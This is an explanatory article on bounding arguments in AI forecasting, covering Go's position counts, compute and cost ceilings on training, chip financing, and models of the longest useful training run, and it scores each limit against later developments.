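# Bounding arguments in AI forecasting: which limits held and which failed

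## What a limit on AI progress claims, and how to score one

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) give a date or a probability. A bounding argument makes the stronger claim that AI progress cannot go above some level, or must reach at least some level, because of a mathematical limit or a limit on something such as chips, money, electricity or training text. Researchers, executives and critics have made such arguments for decades, and by December 2026 enough had happened to check many of them.

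An upper bound is a claim that a quantity cannot exceed a stated value if the stated premises hold. A lower bound is a claim that it cannot fall below one. A point forecast is a single best guess, which may be too high or too low. In the board game Go, each of the 361 points on the board is empty or holds a black or white stone, so there are at most 3³⁶¹ arrangements, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷². This upper bound holds regardless of which arrangements the rules allow. The rules forbid most of them, because every connected group of stones must touch an empty point. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) reports that Achim Flammenkamp estimated by simulation that about 1.2% of the arrangements are legal, or 2.089 × 10¹⁷⁰. John Tromp announced the exact count in January 2016, about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰. The estimate was off by less than one percent, so it was the better guide to the true number, but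 it lacked the bound's guarantee. The upper bound was about 84 times too high, and this gap between a bound and the true value is called its slack.

A disguised forecast is a claim presented as a limit whose value depends on best guesses that could be wrong in either direction. According to Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, experts said roughly that the best Go professionals would stay ahead of computers for at least ten more years. This was worded as a lower bound, but the ten years came from a feeling about the pace of the field, not from a calculation.

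### When an upper bound is a floor

"Upper" and "lower" describe the quantity in a claim, but readers tend to apply them to AI progress, where they often swap. Suppose someone shows that a task needs at most 10³⁰ FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, the unit used to measure the training of AI systems.) This upper bound on need is a lower bound on progress, because the task is within reach once developers can use 10³⁰ FLOP. It therefore sets a latest date. If the task needs at least 10³⁰ FLOP, the claim is an upper bound on progress and sets an earliest date. An upper bound on supply, such as the number of chips factories can make, is also an upper bound on progress.

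The same number can be an upper bound on one quantity and a lower bound on another. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2001), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated from the universe's energy and age that it can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the big bang. Lloyd points out that this is also a lower bound on the operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the whole universe.

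A latest date is usually less reliable than an earliest date, because having enough of one ingredient does not guarantee the result. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, argued that estimates based on brains and evolution of how much computation human-level AI needs are good for "bounding" dates. Karnofsky reasoned that by 2060 developers would be able to afford absurdly large training runs, so it would be mildly surprising if AI had not transformed science and technology by then. Karnofsky put the probability of that transformation at 50% and allowed that 25% or 75% would also be defensible. The argument supports a latest date, but a 50% probability makes it a forecast rather than a bound. Karnofsky also acknowledged that the judgement depends on factors the estimates leave out, such as whether suitable training data will exist.

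### Three parts, shown on Go

A bounding argument about AI combines a limited quantity, an exchange rate (a rule that converts the quantity into capability), and the assumption that there is no other route to the same capability. People who make such an argument often state only the first part.

In Go the limited quantity was computation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) estimates about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ sequences of moves, compared with about 10¹²³ for chess. Visiting each legal position once would take 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ steps, 10⁵⁰ times Lloyd's ceiling for the entire universe, so this limit is very solid.

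The exchange rate converted positions examined into playing strength. Chess seemed to confirm it, since Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions. Even in chess, though, programs stop searching before the end of the game and estimate who is winning. Researchers believed that nobody could write a usable estimate of that sort for Go. This belief served as the third part, though no calculation supported it. After Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told a New York Times reporter that a computer might need a hundred years or longer to beat humans at Go, as the reporter recalled in an article reprinted by the Deccan Herald.

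AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, found the other route with two neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. Silver and colleagues trained the first, the policy network, on 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the human's next move 57% of the time, up from a previous best of 44%. It cuts the breadth of the search by letting the program concentrate on a few plausible moves. The second, the value network, cuts the depth by estimating the winner from the position alone. When the team trained it on every position from complete games, it memorised results, and its error on new games was nearly double its error on the training set. The team then had the program play itself and took one position from each of 30 million separate games, which almost closed the gap. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate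 as playing the position out many times with a strong policy network, and used 15,000 times less computation.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 while examining thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, 4–1. Engelking's *Go, Go AlphaGo* reports that experts had considered even 2030 an optimistic date for such a win.

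Exhaustive search of Go is as impossible now as it was in 1997. The first part of the argument held with fifty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to spare, but the argument failed at the parts nobody had calculated.

### Compute, scaling laws and effective compute

For modern AI the limited quantity is most often training compute, the total number of FLOP used to train a model, which is easier to count than most inputs. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) estimates it for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Developers passed 1.2 million images through the network 90 times, at 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Counting two operations per step and tripling the total to include the backward pass, in which the network learns, gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A second method, which starts from two graphics chips running for five or six days at a third of their peak speed, gives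 nearly the same answer. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three. Eight years after AlexNet, the language model GPT-3 took on the order of 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

A scaling law supplies the first stretch of the exchange rate. It is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. Researchers train a series of models of increasing size and draw a curve through the results. In a simple version,

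L(C) = L∞ + a · C⁻ᵇ

where L is the error in predicting the next token (the unit of text a language model reads and writes, somewhat shorter than a word on average), C is training compute, L∞ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are fitted constants. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the removable error by the same fraction. The formula leaves two things open. It is a fit, so nothing guarantees it beyond the tested range, and it predicts an error rate, which is some distance from knowing what a model can do. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), judges that scaling laws have mostly held. Alexander also notes a kink around 2024, when developers began letting models spend more computation while answering, and the length of task that models could complete started to rise faster. A law about training compute alone has no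 term for that.

The second complication is algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that this requirement halves about every eight months. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. For example, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of a reference year counts as 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. A chip shortage therefore directly limits only one of the two factors, training compute.

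The other factor, algorithmic progress, is very hard to measure. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is a gain of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho attributes much of the gain to better training data, which the word "algorithmic" describes poorly. The gain may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The fitted lines imply a gain of more than 20,000 times at 10²³ FLOP, but that is some five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the pattern is real, a cap on training compute would also limit the benefit of better methods. Either way, a limit in effective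 compute depends on these uncertain estimates and is often really a forecast, whereas a limit in plain FLOP can be firm.

### How errors move dates

People usually quote limits as dates, and the conversion is short. Suppose use of some quantity starts at C₀ and grows at a continuous rate g, so that after t years it is C₀ · e^(gt). It reaches a limit C* after

T = ln(C*/C₀) / g

years. If the true limit is k times larger, ln(k) joins the numerator and the crossing moves by ln(k)/g. Because growth is exponential, a multiplicative error in the limit becomes a fixed delay, however far off the limit is.

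| Growth in use | Limit wrong by 3× | Limit wrong by 10× | Limit wrong by 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months (OpenAI's trend from 2012) | 5 months | 11 months | 34 months |
| 5× a year (Epoch AI's trend since 2020) | 8 months | 17 months | 4.3 years |
| 1.49× a year (chip performance per dollar since 2023, Epoch AI) | 2.8 years | 5.8 years | 17 years |

At recent growth rates, a forecaster can misjudge a limit by a factor of ten and be wrong about when it will be reached by little more than a year. For the same reason, even a limit far above current levels may be reached soon. The rule can mislead once growth has slowed. As the last row shows, if spending stopped rising and only better chips added compute, the same tenfold error would shift the date by nearly six years.

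An error in g is worse, because g divides the whole expression and so rescales the entire wait. In Alexander's example, two well-known forecasts expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year according to later data. Over a distance of twelve orders of magnitude, the wait is about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. A tenfold error in the distance would have moved the date by one or two years. Most of the mistake came from the estimate of algorithmic progress, the input on which Ajeya Cotra, the earlier of the two forecasters, had said she spent the least time.

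### Five verdicts

A limit and its date therefore need separate scores, because the limit can be correct even if the date is badly wrong. The limit itself can receive one of five verdicts, and Go provides an example of each.

| Verdict | What happened | Example from Go |
|---|---|---|
| Violated | The quantity passed the stated value | "At least ten more years" before a program could beat a top professional |
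| Bypassed | The limit stayed true of its own quantity while capability rose by another route | Exhaustive search |
| Held and binding | The quantity ran up against the limit, and progress slowed or stopped there | The computing power available for counting legal positions on large boards |
| Held with slack | The quantity stayed well inside the limit, which constrained nobody | At most 3³⁶¹ positions |
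| Premise withdrawn | An assumption behind the limit proved false, whether or not anything passed the stated value | An early upper bound on the number of possible games, which left out passes |

Counting Go positions shows how one verdict can give way to another. In 1994, programs that tried every arrangement had reached only a board of four by five points, and Tromp and Farnebäck note that six by six would have taken over 10,000 times longer than five by five. In 2000 Les Fables explained how to avoid this by sweeping across the board and remembering only what matters about the edge of the part already covered. This method bypassed the old limit but had its own, because each extra line multiplies the number of edge states by about four and a half. Tromp's program reached 17 by 17 in August 2006 and then got no further for more than seven years, until the astrophysicist Piet Hut offered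 time on a computing cluster.

The rating "held with slack" deserves some suspicion because a true but useless bound can receive it. Lloyd's limit of 10¹²⁰ operations is an example, since no AI developer will ever need to plan around it. A limit that the quantity approached closely without crossing has passed a harder test. Other claims are untested, either because their date has not come or because nobody has tried what they rule out. Karnofsky's expectation for 2060 is one of these, and neither progress short of the event itself nor delay before that year can settle it.

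## When the cost of training was expected to stop the growth of computing power

In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute behind record-setting AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase in about six years. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled about every two years, roughly as fast as chips improved. Most of the faster growth came from researchers paying to run more chips at once, so money looked like the eventual limit. OpenAI thought that limit was still some way off. The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds.

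Two months later, Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could pay for the growth in training compute. Record compute was growing tenfold in just under a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that the record holder, AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million. He assumed a government would spend at most $200 billion on one experiment, which was 1% of US GDP and close to the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. Costs would reach that limit in five to six years. They would reach a company's limit, which he set at $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.7 to 4.6 years. A new kind of hardware that cut prices a thousandfold would add three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could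 last at most 3.5 to 10 years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a House committee to expect it to continue for five more years, which Carey considered a bold prediction.

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Ben Garfinkel argued that if compute had been growing faster than people realised, each unit of it had produced less progress than they believed, and the growth would be harder to sustain. Both points suggested that progress would slow fairly soon unless something major changed.

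### One model for the price of the US economy

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), repeated the exercise with newer data and exact dates. They measured computation in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It cost about $450 on Google's AI chips, if they ran nonstop at their advertised maximum speed. At that price, the 3,640 petaFLOPS-days used to train GPT-3 cost $1.65 million. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was more realistic, but used low prices to avoid exaggerating the slowdown they predicted.

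If the 3.4-month doubling trend had continued to the end of 2021, training a model would have taken just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. On the same trend, the cost of a single model would have passed that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023, the Apollo programme's yearly share of the economy (about $450 billion in today's terms) in October 2024, and US GDP in June 2026.

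Lohn and Musser checked whether cheaper compute would let the trend continue much longer. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the crossing moved to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. The date formula from the previous section explains why these delays are short. On the old trend, compute doubles about 3.5 times a year. Prices that halve every four years slow the growth in cost by a quarter of a doubling a year, which lengthens the wait by about 8%. Prices that halve every two years slow it by half a doubling a year, which lengthens the wait by about 17%. For a wait of about five and a half years from the start of 2021, the delays are 5 months and 11 months.

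The supply of chips implied a similar limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received about 35 million accelerators (chips specialised for AI) a year and that each lasted three years. By December 2025, if the trend continued, training one model would take every accelerator in every data centre for three years. They said the estimate was probably too high, and that a tenfold error would only move the date to December 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (computing capacity in units of one Nvidia H100 chip) by the end of 2025. The H100 is about three times as fast as the A100, the chip Lohn and Musser assumed, so this equals about 60 million A100s, against the 105 million they allowed for. That difference would move the date by less than three months.

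### What happened to the trend

The trend had to end, and it ended before anyone came near these ceilings. The table compares the computing power that Lohn and Musser's trend line implies for each date with estimates of what developers used. The GPT-3 estimate comes from CSET and the rest come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Date | Level on the 3.4-month trend (FLOP) | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
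|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁷ | 1–4 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | about 2 × 10²⁹ | over 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the computing power that the old trend required, so Brockman's forecast that the trend would last five more years failed too. Epoch AI lists Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and its successor Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Grok 4 used about a thousandth of what the old trend required. Lohn and Musser had said that the trend would break by 2024 or so and might have broken already, and they were right on this point.

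From there they argued that progress would have to come mainly from algorithms and from models tailored to particular applications, with only modest increases in compute. They doubted that better algorithms could make up for the slower growth in compute, because between 2012 and 2018 the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 25-fold while the compute used by record models had risen 300,000-fold. They advised governments to put talent ahead of computing power.

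This second step assumed that compute would grow slowly once the trend broke, which the calculation did not show. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold a year. Even if that rate cannot continue, tenfold or fivefold growth remains possible for years longer. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. Measured in orders of magnitude, that is about two thirds of the earlier rate.

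Lohn and Musser's own figures left room for much more growth. They calculated that a model with 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) would need 83,000 chips for a year and cost over $2 billion, which they considered well within a nation-state's budget. That is about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a thousand times the compute used to train GPT-3 and nearly as much as was used for Grok 4. They also suspected that traffic between processors might be the main obstacle to larger models. One of the largest models at the time was trained on 4,480 chips, and OpenAI reportedly went on to train GPT-4 on about 25,000. CSET later softened the conclusion in its *Summary of Scaling AI*, which describes compute as growing more slowly in the 2020s but still calls scaling a viable path to progress.

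### What the runs cost

The cost of a training run depends on what is counted. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train, counting electricity and the value the chips lost during training. Buying those chips cost about $800 million, but the owner can use them again. For four models they studied closely, research staff accounted for 29–49% of development cost and energy for 2–6%. Counting electricity and lost chip value, training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which pointed to a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027.

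Since then spending has risen somewhat faster than the 2.4-fold yearly trend. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, which is roughly what to expect if compute grows fivefold a year and chips improve by 50%. It estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, compared with about $300 million on the 2.4-fold trend. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the cost at Lohn and Musser's prices would have been $2.5 trillion.

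Carey's ceilings have held by a wide margin, as no known run has cost even a tenth of $20 billion. If costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's, a run would reach $20 billion around 2028 and $200 billion around 2030. But the company ceiling looks much easier to exceed than it did in 2018. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Brockman has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute that year. These totals cover experiments and serving customers as well as training, but they show that a company's research budget in 2018 was a poor guide to what it could raise.

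Total AI capital spending in 2026 is approaching $1 trillion a year, or 3% of US GDP by Epoch AI's estimate. Lohn and Musser had used the yearly cost of the Apollo programme, 2.2% of GDP, as one benchmark for what was barely conceivable. They compared AI training with publicly funded science, which earns no revenue, but AI companies can sell the models they train and then use the same chips to serve paying customers.

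### Extrapolating from error rates

Another version of the cost argument was based on how much compute a given improvement in performance would take. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) collected 1,058 papers and fitted curves relating error to compute on several standard tests.

They began with a theoretical minimum. A network that has more parameters than training examples must grow as its data grows, and the compute needed for training is proportional to parameters times examples, so compute rises at least with the square of the data. In statistical theory, error falls at best with the square root of the data. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times the data and sixteen times the compute, which means compute rises at least with the fourth power of performance. Real systems needed far more compute than this minimum. On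 ImageNet, a test of image classification, compute rose with roughly the ninth power of performance when they counted operations per pass through the network, and with about the fourteenth when they estimated it from the hardware and training time.

The best ImageNet error at the time was 11.5%. Extending the fourteenth-power curve implied that reaching 5% would take 10²⁸ FLOP and cost about $100 billion, and that reaching 1% would cost $10²⁰. Thompson and colleagues concluded that deep learning could not reach these targets on existing trends and would need either a fundamental redesign or different methods.

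The ImageNet fit explained only part of the variation, and its projections depended heavily on the shape of the curve. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well as the power law but put the 1% target at 10¹²⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁷. With a gap of 92 orders of magnitude between them, neither fit can serve as a limit, and the projection is better described as a forecast presented as a limit. Only the fourth-power law was a lower bound, and it left plenty of room for further progress.

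Thompson and colleagues also estimated that algorithmic progress was equivalent to ten times more compute every three years. At that rate, closing the missing factor of 10⁵ for the 5% target would take 15 years. It would take 11 years at the later estimate for language models, a halving of the required compute every eight months, and five years at Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain per year. Even in image classification, the best models soon departed from the fitted curve. The leading classifier in the 2020 data had trained on about 1,000 of Google's chips for six days, whereas Lohn and Musser report that the top classifier at the start of 2022 needed 512 chips for two days.

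No known run has used 10²⁸ FLOP, so the forecast has not been tested directly. The advice that came with it has held up better than its arithmetic. Developers found much more efficient methods, mostly within deep learning, while continuing to increase compute. Cheaper chips also helped. At Grok 4's cost per operation, 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $10 billion rather than $100 billion.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the choice to train smaller

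The strongest evidence for Lohn and Musser's inference came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Each earlier GPT generation had used around 100 times more training compute than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released that February.

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers refine it, and reasoning models gain much of their skill at this stage through reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for solving problems. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New reasoning techniques then made extra post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and keep the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration,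 spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training matched the performance that had previously required $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques at GPT-4.5's scale, but that would have taken more experiments and more specially prepared training problems, and rival companies were already ahead in coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the usual hundredfold increase over GPT-4, would have occupied around half of them for three months, and OpenAI needed those chips to serve users and run experiments.

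OpenAI chose to shrink only the final run, under a real but temporary shortage of chips. Its total compute did not fall. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Lohn, quoted in the Transformer article, described xAI's approach to Grok 4 as an attempt to force a result with money: "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy."

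Part of the 2022 inference still holds. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew much faster. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than smaller ones from competing companies. For a while, better methods improved the leading models more than bigger final training runs did. Garfinkel's expectation was less accurate, because progress did not slow when compute growth did.

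Epoch AI expected the lull to be short. Post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months and would soon make up most of a model's training compute at that rate. Developers could then increase it only by making the whole run larger, so Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 in 2026, but the prediction is hard to check because outside estimates for closed models have been scarce since early 2025. Grok 4 may also no longer hold the record for training compute, since a larger run could have gone without an estimate.

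### Whether financing will bind

In 2026 the question shifted from the cost of a single training run to whether AI companies could borrow enough for the data centres they need for all their work. The largest developers spend far more than they earn. Epoch AI, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and had revenue of $4.5 billion.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic financed a planned $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure, which it announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly the full amount. A company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the loans from the lease payments. Five further projects have raised $15.2 billion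 for data centres that the company Fluidstack will rent on Anthropic's behalf.

Suppliers guarantee most of this debt. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, covers up to a reported $29 billion of losses on $30 billion of the chip loans, and Google guarantees Fluidstack's rent. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

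The case is good evidence because much of the lending came before Anthropic's revenue jumped to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, but it covers only one company, the fastest-growing one. About 87% of the chip debt depends on Broadcom's credit, so the deal is better evidence of how much financial risk suppliers will take on than of how much lenders would trust an AI company alone. The Information reported the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck, in an article about a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies rent out computing power and have to raise the money for it, so they know the problem well but also have an interest in describing it as urgent. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes another risk: developers often have to buy capacity before they know the demand, and excess capacity reduces their margins.

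Spending has so far been close to forecasts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) measured capital spending of $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with its projection of $155.1 billion.

The cost argument also applies to slower growth, but over a longer horizon. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, keeping that pace would require total capital spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year, even if chips improve by 50% annually. Starting from 3% of US GDP, spending would pass 10% in a little over a year and exceed all of GDP in about three and a half years. Epoch AI argues that growth at this rate cannot last unless AI dramatically speeds up the economy. It does not conclude that progress would then stop abruptly, because companies would keep adding better chips for years even if spending stayed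 flat.

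## How long one training run can usefully last

A developer who cannot afford more chips can still get more computation by running the same chips for longer. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that this has a limit because chips and methods improve during the run, so a competitor who starts later with better ones can overtake the developer. The Human Genome Project faced such a competitor. It began in 1990 and still expected to need five more years in 1998, when Craig Venter founded a company to do the work in two with newer sequencing methods. The project changed its plans in response, and both groups finished a first draft at about the same time.

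### The best time to start

Suppose a developer must finish by a deadline T, has a fixed budget, and spends all of it on chips on the day S when training starts. The chips deliver H(S) FLOP per dollar per year, and H grows at a continuous rate g, so H(S) = H₀ · e^(gS). By the deadline each dollar has bought

F = H(S) · (T − S)

Waiting raises the first factor and lowers the second. The derivative of F with respect to S is H(S) · [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when

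T − S = 1/g

The best length for a training run is 1/g, where g is the yearly growth rate of compute per dollar. A developer planning a longer run gains more from better chips by waiting than it loses in training time, while one planning a shorter run should have started earlier. Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that compute per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, so g = 0.281 and the best length is 3.55 years.

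A developer can train for longer than this, but the claim is that such a run would lose to others. Sevilla and colleagues reasoned that many labs start runs at different times, so the lab with the most compute-intensive model in any quarter will be the one whose run came closest to the best length, even if no lab plans that way. The penalty for missing the best length is mild, however. According to the formula, a run twice as long still gets 74% as much compute per dollar, and a run half as long gets 82%, so a developer with another reason to train for a long time would give up little.

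### What each added premise does to the limit

Training methods improve as well as chips, so a run that starts later gets more out of each FLOP, and the two growth rates add. Sevilla and colleagues took the rate for methods from image recognition, where efficiency rose 44-fold in seven years, a growth rate of 0.541 a year. The best length then falls to 1/(0.281 + 0.541), or 1.22 years. The article's headline claim that runs will last less than 14 to 15 months comes from this variant.

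Budgets were rising as well. Record training compute had doubled every 6.3 months, a continuous growth rate of 1.31 per year, and subtracting the improvement in chips leaves 1.03 for spending. A developer who waits can therefore spend more, and the best run length is 9.1 months with growth in both chips and budgets. With all three kinds of growth it is 6.5 months. The first version of the article gave 2.5 months for this case because it used 3.84 instead of 1.03 for budget growth. Epoch AI corrected the figure in June 2023 after a reader, Nick Gabrieli, noticed the mistake, but the article's conclusion still gives 2.5 months as the low end of its range.

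These variants assume that a developer buys all its chips at the start. In practice it can pause a run, save the model, and resume on more machines. Rising budgets then give no reason to delay the start, because the developer can buy more chips as money comes in, and the best length returns to 3.55 years. In May 2026 Epoch AI added a case, worked out by Sebastian DeLorenzo, in which the developer can add chips during the run but must keep the methods it started with. The best length is then 10.2 months, shorter than the 1.22 years for chips and methods alone, because most of the computing power arrives late in the run. Starting later therefore loses little compute and lets the whole run use better methods.

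The last column below repeats the calculation with much faster software progress, tenfold a year, which Anson Ho gave as a best guess for Epoch AI in 2026.

| What improves over time | Best length, 2022 growth rates | Best length if software improves tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| Chips and software | 1.2 years | 4.6 months |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months | 9.1 months |
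| Chips, budgets and software | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| Chips and budgets, with chips added during the run | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| Chips, budgets and software, with chips added during the run | 10.2 months | 4.0 months |

Including software progress always shortens the limit, but it also makes the limit depend on the rate that researchers know least about. Across Ho's 80% range for that rate, twofold to fiftyfold a year, the best run length with improving chips and software falls from about 12 months to about 3. The limit based on hardware alone is a much safer claim, but it is too long to constrain any plan a developer is likely to make.

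An upper bound on run length should use a low estimate of growth in chip and software performance, since slower growth makes longer runs worthwhile. Sevilla and colleagues thought their software figure was too low, which is partly why they expected their run lengths to be overestimates. But even a bound based on a low estimate of past growth could be too short if growth slows down. If chips and software stopped improving, the argument would put no limit on run length.

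### Ninety-five runs, and the longest of them

In 2023 a student working with Epoch AI researchers checked the model against actual training runs. Most of the 746 runs in the initial dataset had no recorded length, and 95 remained after filtering. The longest had lasted 4,320 hours, or about six months. This exceeded the model's tightest limit, which a newer estimate of software progress had shortened from 6.5 months to 5.4. It did not exceed the limits from the other variants, which were 9.1 months, just under 10 months and 3.6 years.

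The length and date of the record run match OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system trained for 180 days between 30 June 2018 and 22 April 2019 and beat the world champions on 13 April. Restarts and returns to earlier versions account for the rest of the ten months. If one counts only the 180 days of training, the run fits within the model's original limit of 6.5 months, with about two weeks to spare. If one counts calendar time, the run lasted 9.7 months and exceeded even the 9.1-month variant.

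OpenAI Five also violated the model's assumption that a developer cannot change its methods once training has begun. Berner and colleagues changed theirs more than twenty times, using a technique they called surgery. It builds a new network that plays as well as the old one and can keep learning, even if the new network has a different shape. They changed the reward, the inputs and the network this way, and moved to a new version of the game eight days before the match with the champions. A developer who can add improvements during a run has less reason to delay starting it.

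The student also found that developers do not behave as they do in the model. The average run used a chip 2.54 years out of date, which roughly halved its compute per dollar. New chips come out only every year or two, so a developer who waits a few months usually gets the same chip anyway. Developers can also rent chips, or put them to other work afterwards, which makes buying late much cheaper than it is in the model. Longer runs got more compute per dollar, even among runs of over 100 hours, so most developers could have gained by training for longer. The advantage of longer runs is partly built into the measure, which multiplies a chip's performance per dollar by the length of the run. People associated with the open research group EleutherAI told the student that progress was too unpredictable to plan around, and that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware partway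 through.

The student was more than 95% confident that the model did not describe past decisions, but still considered the longer limits plausible. Most runs were so much shorter than these limits that they would have been consistent with almost any model. The student's own limit of about six months for runs before 2030 came from the longest run in the data, which is a weak basis because the data cover only what people have done so far.

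Jaime Sevilla later defended the limit while conceding much of the criticism. He thought developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still found the argument for the limit coherent and expected a limit of about a year to roughly hold as long as chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates. His explanation relies on competition and requires no calculation of compute per dollar. Competition could easily keep runs under a year, but this explanation doesn't give a specific maximum length.

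### The revision to nine months

In 2025 Epoch AI recalculated the limit with newer growth rates. It assumed that software improves threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold, and that compute per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year. This gave a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI also fitted a trend to 38 language models, each among the five largest by compute when released, and found that their training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that pace the largest runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

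Longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so the limit on run length matters even though nobody is likely to notice when it takes effect. If compute is growing fivefold a year and longer runs stop contributing a factor of 1.4, growth falls to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers add chips faster. Epoch AI mentioned both slower growth and faster chip additions as possibilities.

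The revision left out rising budgets, on the grounds that developers can add chips during a run. The case Epoch AI published in May 2026 shows that this is not quite right, because budgets still matter when software improves too. With the 2025 growth rates for chips and software and the old growth rate for budgets, the 2026 equation gives about 6.6 months instead of 8.6.

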